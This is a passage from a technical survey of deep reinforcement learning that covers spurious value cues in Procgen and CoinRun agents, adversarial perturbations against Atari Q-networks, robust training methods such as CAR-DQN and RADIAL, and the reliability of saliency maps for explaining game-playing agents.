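In Pong, the agent needs only the ball to decide where to put its paddle, and in the pellet corridor, the pellets alone determine the return. A network that used only these features would lose nothing. In other games, a network can't predict the return accurately without using irrelevant details. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes this problem in Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent on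 200 levels of a game and test it on new ones.

One example comes from the platform game Ninja, where the player earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels begin with essentially the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, and the correct action is the same in both. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 steps to finish the one with a blue background. The true value at the start is higher in the shorter level because the reward is nearer, and the critic's estimate was higher there too.

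The background identifies the level, so the critic can use it at the start to estimate how much of the level is left. The positions of the bombs and the platform don't show this, because the rest of the level is still off the screen. A black background doesn't make a level shorter, but a critic trained only on these levels can learn to associate black with a higher value.

A calculation shows how strongly training favours this cue. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two starting values are

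$$10 \times 0.99^{24} = 7.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.99^{50} = 6.05$$

A critic that ignores the background must give both openings the same estimate. Its best estimate is the average, 6.95, which leaves a squared error of about 0.82 for each opening. The critic can reduce this error to zero by using the background, so gradient descent pushes it to do so. In the pellet corridor, by contrast, training did not favour the counter over the pellets.

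Learning this helps the network much less with choosing an action. Suppose one action makes progress and another wastes a step. Wasting a step multiplies the value by 0.99, which lowers it by 0.079 in the short level and 0.061 in the long one. These reductions differ by only 0.018, while the values differ by 1.81. A network that had to predict only the reduction could ignore the background and still have a squared error of less than 0.0001.

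Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry. In many actor-critic agents, the policy and the critic share hidden layers, so the policy also receives the features that the critic needs to distinguish levels. On a new level, those features can cause the policy to choose poor actions.

### Separating the value from the policy

Earlier work had found that agents learned much worse when the critic had its own network. The signal that trains the policy is noisy and often weak, and the critic's training helps the shared layers learn useful features.

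Raileanu and Fergus therefore replaced the critic's signal with another one. They trained a separate value network, and had the policy network predict the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would ordinarily do:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ removes most of the effect of the level's length, as in the calculation above. The researchers also trained a second small network to guess which of two frames from the same game came first, and trained the policy's hidden layers to make this guess as hard as possible. If the second network can't tell early frames from late ones, the hidden layers probably carry little information about how much of the level is left.

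The resulting agent generalised better to new Procgen levels than agents trained with any earlier method. This fits the claim that the critic had been making the shared layers encode level details, but doesn't prove it. The method changes several parts of training at once, and we can't tell from scores on new levels which features caused the improvement. One could test the critic directly by swapping the backgrounds of the two Ninja levels and checking whether the value estimates swap too.

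*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) also starts from the idea that agents wrongly associate reward with background elements. Its method randomly swaps neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer's output during training, which makes it harder for agents to memorise exactly where things appear. Agents trained this way also generalised better on Procgen. But the swaps disturb the positions of enemies and platforms as well as scenery, so the improvement can't be attributed only to relying less on the background.

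### What the asymmetry implies for Q-networks

All of this concerns actor-critic agents, but the calculation applies to Q-networks as well. A Q-value is the state's value plus the advantage of the action, and the network has to get the sum right. In the Ninja example, the level changes each Q-value by 1.81, while the choice between moving and wasting a step changes it by about 0.07. Training therefore gains far more from recognising the level than from ranking those two actions. (An action that kills the player would make a much larger difference.)

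A Q-network can't separate the policy from the critic, because the agent chooses its actions from the Q-values. Rainbow comes closer by computing the state's value and the advantages in separate branches and adding their outputs, but both branches use the same convolutional layers.

If a black background in a new, long level raises a Q-network's value for every action by 1.8, the greedy action stays the same. But the values of two good actions may differ by only 0.07, so their order can change if the background shifts one value slightly more than the other.

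Raileanu and Fergus didn't train Q-networks, so this remains a prediction. It would be fairly easy to test by training a DQN on 200 levels, then changing only the background and measuring how much the average Q-value changes and how often the greedy action changes.

### Finding objects in a CoinRun critic

The critic should rely less on level details as the number of training levels grows. If thousands of levels with a black background vary widely in length, the background no longer predicts a level's length, and the critic does best by giving them all the same starting value.

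In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found some evidence that objects in a level act as value cues in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and other hazards. Their agent was an actor-critic trained with PPO. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to an output, to find which objects raised or lowered the critic's value estimate. They grouped the activations into a few features, many of which corresponded to recognisable objects.

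The method also helped trace errors in the value estimate, which sometimes jumped because the network had responded to an object that wasn't there. These false detections were too brief to affect how the agent played.

They then tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to a particular hazard. The edited agents failed more often because of that hazard and otherwise played much as before. This is stronger evidence than the gazes in Enduro, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change to the network and then made the change. But it was the policy that failed. Although the policy shares hidden layers with the critic, its failures don't directly confirm what the critic's estimate depends on.

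Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on more levels generalised better and had more features that people could interpret. The researchers propose that interpretable features develop when the training situations are diverse enough to require them. The result is a correlation, and it depends on people's judgements of which features were interpretable.

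If the proposal is right, the hidden layers of an ordinary Atari DQN, which trains without such variety, should contain fewer clean object features than the CoinRun agent's and more features that combine objects with their usual surroundings. Even a clean feature can leave it unclear which cue the critic values. The coin in CoinRun always lies at the end of the level, so a critic that responds to the coin may be valuing the coin itself or the end of the level.

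### Whether using a reliable cue is an error

One can object that none of these networks has made a mistake. The estimate that minimises the squared error is the average return among all the training situations that look the same:

$$\hat V(o) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[R_t \mid o_t = o\right]$$

Here $o$ is everything the network sees, including the background. If levels with black backgrounds are shorter in training, then black is evidence of a higher return, and a critic that ignores it discards useful information. People similarly use dark clouds to predict rain without knowing how clouds work. On this view, a cue becomes "spurious" only when someone changes the game so that the cue no longer predicts return.

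This is right about what training asks for, and in normal Pong, copying the opponent works very well.

The objection is weaker for Ninja, because the agent is trained on 200 levels so that it can play new ones. Bertoin and Rachelson argue that all levels of a game belong to a single decision problem, and that training covers only some of its states. On this view, a critic that associates black with short levels has values that are right for its training data but wrong for the problem it was meant to solve.

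Cues that depend on how the agent plays are also harder to learn. For example, the relation between the score and the remaining reward depends on how well the agent usually plays, so it can change as the agent improves during training, and a network that relies on such a cue has to keep relearning it. Pong's opponent doesn't pose this problem, because the game's code keeps it near the ball whatever the agent does.

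The objection also does not address what the network represents. A Q-network that locates the ball directly and one that infers the ball's position from the opponent may be equally accurate in training, but their accuracy differs as soon as the opponent stops moving.

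## Adversarial perturbations and features people cannot see

A person can point to the score, the opponent's paddle or a level's background on the screen. Q-values might also depend on patterns that have no human description, such as a faint texture spread over the whole frame. The main evidence for this comes from adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that are calculated to make a network give a wrong output and are usually too small for people to notice.

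### How tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible Q-value, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant: $Q(x,a) = w_a \cdot x + b_a$. An attacker may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing the $i$-th value by $\eta_i$ changes the Q-value by $w_i \eta_i$. The most this can add is $\varepsilon |w_i|$, when the attacker brightens a pixel with a positive weight or darkens one with a negative weight. Doing this to every input value gives

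$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad \Delta Q = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

For a neural network, the attacker takes the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to the input instead of the weights, and sets the perturbation to $\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

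If the 28,224 brightness values in a DQN's input run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels is 1/255. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. A change of one step per pixel can then shift the Q-value by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{28{,}224 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 1.1$$

Random changes of the same size as an adversarial perturbation mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute size of 0.01, a random pattern of ups and downs typically shifts the Q-value by only 0.0066, 1/168 as much as the adversarial perturbation does.

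To change the greedy action, the attacker has to close the gap between two Q-values. That gap depends on the difference between the two actions' weights, so the attacker can change it by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{a,i} - w_{b,i}|$. If those differences also average 0.01, one brightness step can close a gap of 1.1. The gap between "up" and "down" in the Pong trace, about 1.6 just before a miss, would take two steps to close. A gap of 0.07, as in the Ninja example, would take a sixteenth of a step.

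This calculation shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a deep network. The weights are invented, and a real Q-network is linear only within small regions of its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial perturbations to networks being too linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers were less linear along the gradient sign direction than along random ones.

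### Attacks on trained Atari agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents trained on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They compared DQN with TRPO and A3C, which train a policy's action probabilities directly. All the agents used the 2015 DQN's preprocessing and network design. For each game and method, they trained five agents, kept up to three of the best and averaged each result over ten plays.

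A very small change to the input usually has no effect on a DQN's greedy action, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to calculate the attack. This amounts to increasing the loss

$$J(x) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(x,b)} - Q(x,a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the greedy action on the original frame. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves $J$ unchanged, so the attack targets differences between actions. Its success doesn't show whether the overall level of the Q-values is stable.

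In many cases, a perturbation of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of a brightness step, so saving the altered frame as an 8-bit image would remove it. An attacker would need direct access to the numbers entering the network, because a real Atari screen couldn't display so small a change.

All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, but DQNs were the most vulnerable, especially to small changes across the whole frame in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The networks had the same design, so the difference probably comes from training or from how the agents choose actions. One possible reason is that the Q-values of two actions are often close, because an agent can make up for a poor move at the next step, while policy training can push the probability of the better action close to 1 even when its advantage is small. Huang and colleagues did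 not test this explanation.

They also tried concentrating the change on the pixels with the most effect. With a total budget of $0.001 \times 28{,}224 = 28.2$, an attacker can turn about 28 input values from black to white. Such attacks did the most damage for a given $\varepsilon$. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN missed the real ball. A person can easily describe that pattern, so this example is evidence that the network responds to things that look like the ball rather than to a hidden feature.

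Perturbations calculated for one agent also worked on others. They did less damage to another agent trained with the same method, and less still to one trained with a different method, but performance dropped significantly in most games. Independently, Kos and Song (2017) found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that very small perturbations fooled an A3C agent in Pong, though that agent uses a policy rather than a Q-network.

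### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Why would a well-trained network respond so strongly to changes that look like nothing? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the changes alter patterns that really do predict the right answer. They studied image classifiers, and defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

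$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, *non-robust* feature meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any $\gamma$. For a value network, the two labels could stand for returns above and below average.

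Suppose every input value is 0.001 brighter than usual when the coming return is high and 0.001 darker when it is low, with independent random variation of about 0.05 in each value. Guessing from one value whether the return will be high or low would be right about 51% of the time. Averaging all 28,224 values reduces the random variation to 0.0003, so a guess from the average would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Changing every value by 1/255, or 0.0039, in the opposite direction would reverse the prediction. Training favors using this pattern because it predicts the return, whether or not a person can see it.

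To test their proposal, Ilyas and colleagues took an image of one class, such as a dog, and altered it slightly until a trained classifier labelled it a cat. They stored the altered image with the label "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set. They then trained a new classifier on this set, whose labels look wrong to a person, and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

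With new labels chosen at random, the second classifier got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible features then pointed to the wrong answer, but the classifier still got 43.7% right. If the perturbations had been meaningless glitches of the first classifier, the second could not have learned to recognise real images from them.

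Some perturbations do appear to be glitches, however. Ilyas and colleagues cite a set that Preetum Nakkiran constructed. A new classifier can't learn to recognise ordinary images from it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such perturbations "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. A successful attack on a DQN could therefore exploit either a predictive feature or a blind spot.

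### Directions shared across states and games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for non-robust features in agents trained with Double DQN. The method finds a small change to one frame that alters the greedy action, then adds that change, scaled to a fixed size, to every frame of a different playthrough. If the change exploited only a peculiarity of the first frame, it should do little harm in the other playthrough.

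Korkmaz measured the harm as

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{attacked score}}{\text{normal score} - \text{worst score}}$$

where the worst score comes from always choosing the worst action. An impact of 1 therefore means that the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. The table gives averages over ten episodes, using an attack method that favours changing few pixels.

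| Game | New change for every frame | One change, from the same game | One change, from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A single change calculated from one frame could ruin a whole game, and sometimes did more damage than calculating a new change for every frame. Korkmaz's explanation for James Bond is that the single change kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the new changes pushed it towards different actions. The damage therefore depends partly on how harmful it is to repeat one action in a particular game, and not only on how many decisions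 the attack changes.

Changes transferred between games much less consistently with a second attack method. With this method, changes from another game had impacts of only 0.02 in Bank Heist, 0.04 in Crazy Climber and 0.02 in Time Pilot, but 0.92 in Road Runner and 0.97 in Pong.

Korkmaz also counted which actions the agents switched to. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the switches were to one action. In Bank Heist, 38% were to one action, and in James Bond 35%. In Road Runner, 28% were to the two actions that move the player directly left. An even spread over 17 alternatives would give each action about 6%. Korkmaz takes the shift towards one action as evidence that the change mimics a non-robust feature that the agent uses to choose that action.

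### Sensitivity without a predictive feature

An agent's sensitivity to a direction does not by itself show that the direction matches a pattern that predicts the return. In a linear Q-network, adding a small multiple of the weights $w_b$ to the frame raises the value of action $b$ by the same amount in every state, even if $w_b$ doesn't match any such pattern. Korkmaz proves that, under certain conditions on the weights and values, such an agent is highly sensitive to the direction $w_b$. The proof does not require $w_b$ to match a predictive pattern.

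A network can even be sensitive to pixels about which it has learned nothing. For a linear Q-value, each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = 2\alpha\,(y - Q(x,a))\,x$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $y$ the target. If pixel $i$ is black in every training frame, $x_i$ is always 0, and its weight stays at its random starting value. Suppose a quarter of the inputs, 7,056 values, are always black, with random weights that average 0.01 in absolute size. Brightening the half with positive weights by one step raises the Q-value by about 0.14. These pixels never predicted anything in training, so training did not determine how the network would respond when they changed.

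A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so its first layer wouldn't have leftover weights for particular pixels. It can still respond in arbitrary ways to patterns that never occur in the game.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, prove that almost every state can be vulnerable even if the Q-values are nearly perfect on average. (This is a different Li from the one who developed Causal-DQN.) Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and an attacker can move the observed state by 0.01. The Q-values are exactly right except in 100 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where the wrong action has the highest value. The agent chooses wrongly in only 0.1% of states, but the attacker can reach a spike from every state. If training could keep the largest error small, instead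 of the average error, only states near a real change in the best action would remain vulnerable.

The proof shows that such Q-functions can exist, but not that trained DQNs learn them. Random leftover weights differ between networks, so a perturbation that exploits them in one agent shouldn't work on another. Huang and colleagues' perturbations did work on other agents, though less well, which suggests that the agents share some sensitivities and that leftover weights don't explain all of the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues would explain these shared sensitivities by shared predictive features, but networks of the same design could also share the same flaws.

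The transfer of perturbations between *games* is harder to explain by features that predict return. There is no obvious reason why a faint pattern that correlates with high return in Road Runner would also do so in Pong. Korkmaz proposes that the Atari games share correlated non-robust features. A general weakness of convolutional networks could also produce this transfer.

The retraining test could distinguish between the two explanations for a Q-network. A researcher would save frames from a trained DQN's games and randomly assign each a high or low value. They would then alter each frame slightly until the DQN gives it the assigned value, and train a new network of a different design on the altered frames and their assigned values. Finally, they could compare the new network's predictions on unaltered frames from new games with the returns the agent received.

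Because the values are assigned at random, the visible ball and bricks don't help predict them. If a new network trained on the perturbed frames and these values still makes predictions that correlate with real returns, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict return in the game. No correlation would suggest blind spots, and a weak correlation might mean a mixture of the two. Neither Huang and colleagues' attacks nor Korkmaz's transfer tests include this retraining step, so they can't show which explanation is right.

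### Training Q-networks to resist perturbations

Other researchers have tried to remove the sensitivity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe the problem as a game in which the true state stays the same, but an adversary chooses what the agent sees from a set $B(s)$ of slightly altered frames. For DQN, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

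$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c\right\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the greedy action on the unaltered frame. The penalty is computed on the altered frame where another action's value is highest relative to that of $a^*$, and it pushes the two values apart until $a^*$ leads by $c$.

Zhang and colleagues used the same principle to train PPO agents that control simulated robots. On the Humanoid robot, an ordinary agent's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while the score of an agent trained with their penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, the penalty made less difference, raising the score under the strongest attack from 734 to 1,403. These results show that the approach can protect a policy, but not what a Q-network represents.

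RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, also considers how much a mistake would cost. Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, gives its loss as the expected value of

$$\sum_a \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)\big) \cdot \max\big(0,\, \overline{Q}(s,a) - \underline{Q}(s,a^*) + \eta\big)$$

where $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are upper and lower bounds on a Q-value over all allowed changes, and $\eta$ is a safety margin. Suppose the best action has a value of 2.0 and another has 1.5, and an attacker can move either by 0.4. Their ranges overlap by 0.3. With no margin, the penalty is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$.

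Li and colleagues based CAR-DQN on their proof about average and largest errors. It trains on an approximation of the largest Bellman error over the altered frames. They assume that a small perturbation never changes which action is really best, and prove that the best policy without an attacker is then also the best against one. Zhang and colleagues had shown that, under attack, there may be no single policy that is best in every state, but their example lets the attacker make one state look like another that requires a different action. Tiny changes to an Atari frame rarely do that, because moving the ball even slightly changes a few pixels a lot.

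Li and colleagues report that CAR-DQN performs well with and without attacks. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), extends the analysis to agents that train a policy directly. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library, has made the attacks easier to run by letting researchers combine different attacks and defences on a trained DQN.

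Robust training doesn't protect against every perturbation. In the study of shared directions, Korkmaz also applied perturbations calculated for ordinary Double DQN agents to agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The impact was 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.00 in Pong. Korkmaz concludes that the robust agents had learned similar non-robust features. But Zhang and colleagues limit how much each pixel can change, while Korkmaz limited the overall size of the perturbation and favoured changing few pixels. Some pixels may therefore have changed by more than the agents had been trained to resist.

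### What robust training does to the other Q-values

The penalties protect the top action but do little to ensure that the other Q-values still estimate the return. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested this by making agents take their second-best action in some states. Agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty lost more of their score than ordinary Double DQN agents.

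Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the lowest-valued action. "Counterfactual" values are those of actions the agent doesn't take. The agent takes the action being tested in a random fraction of states and its greedy action in the rest. The table gives the share of the possible score lost, averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1.

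| Game | Training | Second-best action | Lowest-valued action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | ordinary | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| Bank Heist | robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| Road Runner | ordinary | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Road Runner | robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | ordinary | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

If the Q-values ranked the actions correctly, taking the lowest-valued action should reduce performance the most. In all three games, the robust agents' performance fell less when they took that action than when they took the action they ranked second. Korkmaz found similar problems with RADIAL and Li and colleagues' method.

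The penalty itself can cause this. It is largest for whichever action comes closest to overtaking the best one, so training pushes that action's value down, even if it is the second-best choice. Its value can then fall below that of a worse action without changing the greedy choice. Korkmaz proves this for a problem with two states and three actions, where a wrong ordering gives a lower total loss than the correct Q-values.

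The robust agents also gave their best actions higher values than ordinary agents with similar scores did. Korkmaz illustrates how this can arise with a linear Q-function and two states a distance of 1 apart. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the correct values of the two actions are 0.005 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1.0 in the second. Moving 0.024 from the first state towards the second reverses the order. Changing the first pair to 0.8 and 0.7 prevents this, but makes the best action's value 160 times too high. Raising 0.005 to 0.011 would also keep the order the same within a distance of 0.05, so the example shows that robustness can conflict with accurate values, but not that the error has to be large.

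The ordinary agents' results also partly support the claim that Q-values measure return. In Bank Heist and Road Runner, taking the second-best action reduced the return much less than taking the lowest-valued one, so the ordering of the actions below the best one carried information about the return. The values of these actions could have been almost arbitrary, because actions the agent rarely tries get little direct correction. In Freeway, the reductions were 0.302 and 0.311, a difference about as large as the measurement error.

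## How far saliency maps can be trusted

Several claims about value cues began with a saliency map. Zahavy and colleagues inferred from such maps that DQNs rely on the score, and Yang and colleagues inferred that an Enduro agent recognises dawn. But a map that is bright on the ball and the paddle would also fit the view that the network encodes the state of the game. Both sides use saliency maps as evidence, so much of their disagreement is about what the maps measure.

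There are several ways to calculate a saliency map, and they can give different answers for the same frame.

### Gradients, blurs and masks

The simplest map uses input gradients, as Zahavy and colleagues did. For each input pixel $x_i$, it shows $|\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x_i|$, the sensitivity of the Q-value to that pixel's brightness. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a Q-network with separate branches for the state's value and the advantages, a design that Rainbow later adopted. The network combines the two branches as

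$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of actions. Averaging over the actions shows that $V(s)$ is the mean of the Q-values. One map shows $|\nabla_x V(s)|$ and the other $|\nabla_x A(s,a^*)|$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage.

In Enduro, the value map was bright on the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map was almost blank when the road ahead was empty and lit up when a car was directly in front. This division makes sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road, but the published example is two frames from one game.

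Separate maps are useful because the differences between actions can be tiny. Wang and colleagues found that a trained Double DQN had an average state value of about 15 in Seaquest, while the best action led the second-best by about 0.04. A feature that shifts one action's value by 0.05 can therefore change the greedy action but be practically invisible on a map of $Q(s,a)$.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a gradient can point towards changes that make no visual sense. They blur part of the screen instead. If $I$ is the current frame, $B$ is a blurred copy, and $M$ is a mask that is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

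$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + B \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They run the network on both frames and record

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2$$

Here $\pi$ denotes the policy's action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The agents were actor-critics trained with A3C, so there is one map for the policy and another for the critic.

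Blurring the ball spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. Blurring an empty area changes nothing, so that area gets a score of zero even if the agent depends on no enemy being there. Because the score squares the change in value, the map also doesn't show whether an object raises or lowers the value.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, kept the direction. They find the objects on the screen, paint over one at a time in the background colour, and compute

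$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. They call an object "good" if $w$ is positive and "bad" if it is negative. This method was designed with Q-networks in mind, and it gives one number per object instead of a cloud of pixels.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argued that all of these maps mark things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, removing the white queen makes every move worse, so the queen gets a high score although it plays no part in the winning tactic. Their method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into relative ones:

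$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the altered state. If the alteration changes all Q-values equally, $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then leaves out $\hat a$, converts the remaining Q-values in the same way, and measures how much their proportions have changed. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, is zero if the proportions are the same. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K = 1/(1+D)$:

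$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A small example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose a Q-network gives 2.0 for moving left, 1.5 for staying and 1.0 for moving right. The table shows the effect of masking each of three objects. The value measure uses the highest Q-value as $V$.

| Effect of masking the object | Q-values afterwards (left, stay, right) | Value measure $S_V$ | Object measure $w$ | SARFA | Greedy action afterwards |
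|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers everything by 1 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | left |
| Lowers only "left" | 1.4, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.26 | stay |
| Raises only "stay" | 2.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.29 | stay |

The value and object measures are highest for the one object that doesn't affect the choice. The object measure also misses the third object completely, although the agent would have stayed where it was without that object. The third object might be an enemy that makes staying dangerous.

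Puri and colleagues would want the third object to score low, because it affects an action other than the chosen one. This seems wrong for a greedy agent, which moves left only because staying looks worse. The correction hardly lowers the score here anyway. SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.04, as in Seaquest, reversing their order changes $\Delta p$ by only 0.02, so a change that reverses the decision scores about 0.04.

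### The hint-pixel test

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For some agents, these pixels marked the action an expert agent was most likely to take, while for control agents they had random values.

All the agents learned to copy the expert and scored at or above human level by the end of training. The researchers couldn't tell from watching them play which agents had useful hints. The policy maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games, because only the agents with useful hints had high saliency on the hint pixels.

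The control agents also had bright pixels at the top of the screen, but the method marked these pixels only when they influenced the agent's choice, so it wasn't just marking anything bright.

But this was an easy test in some ways. The agents learned by supervised imitation to match the expert's action on every frame, and the hint fully revealed that action. The hint pixels were also in a fixed place, separate from everything else on the screen. A value cue such as the score, by contrast, only partly predicts the return, and other things on the screen carry some of the same information. The test also involved no value output, so it can't show that a saliency map of a value output would highlight a value cue.

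Researchers could test Q-networks in a similar way. They could record games, add a pixel whose brightness encodes the discounted return that followed, and train a network to predict that return. The network's value map should then highlight this pixel but not one whose brightness has been shuffled.

### Whether maps help people

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of an overfit, hint-using agent and a control agent playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the overfit agent. After the students watched the same videos with maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% the overfit agent, and 67.7% said the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing could account for part of the improvement, but it seems unlikely to explain why so many identified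 the hint pixels.

Iyer and colleagues got weaker results when they tested 40 people on maps from a Double DQN that had learned Ms. Pac-Man with extra inputs marking the objects. Participants judged whether a map belonged to a video clip and were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder task, they predicted Pac-Man's next move. Those given maps were right 58.0% of the time and those given ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that wasn't significant.

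The maps did help in some situations. In one clip, the agent kept moving Pac-Man down towards the pellets. Of the people with maps, 60% predicted this, while 75% of those with only screenshots expected her to turn left for a cherry. People who see only the game tend to predict what they would do themselves.

Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to forty players, who solved 56.7% without a map, 72.4% with SARFA maps, and 40.8% with maps based on the blur method's formulas. For maps based on the object measure, their table gives 24.6%, but they describe these maps in the text as marginally better than none, so either the table or the text must be wrong. The maps were meant to explain moves by Stockfish, a chess engine, but a map that marks the pieces involved in the right move also hints at that move. Better puzzle-solving shows that the maps were useful, but not that they described the engine's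 calculation correctly.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) similarly argue in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that user studies in general may measure only how convincing a saliency map looks.

### When two inputs carry the same information

A map can also miss something that the network uses. Suppose a Q-value is the larger of two inputs:

$$Q = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

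If both inputs are 1, then $Q = 1$. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to 0 leaves $Q = 1$, so a saliency map made by masking one input at a time shows zero for both, although masking them together lowers $Q$ to 0.

Gradient saliency maps can also misstate how much an input matters. Suppose $Q = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1.01$ and $x_2 = 1$. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the map puts all the importance on $x_1$, although masking it would lower $Q$ by only 0.01. A DQN can easily compute this function, because its hidden units replace negative numbers with zero and $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$.

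The opposite error occurs with $Q = \min(x_1, x_2)$. Masking either input lowers $Q$ from 1 to 0, so the map gives each input the full credit and the two scores add up to 2.

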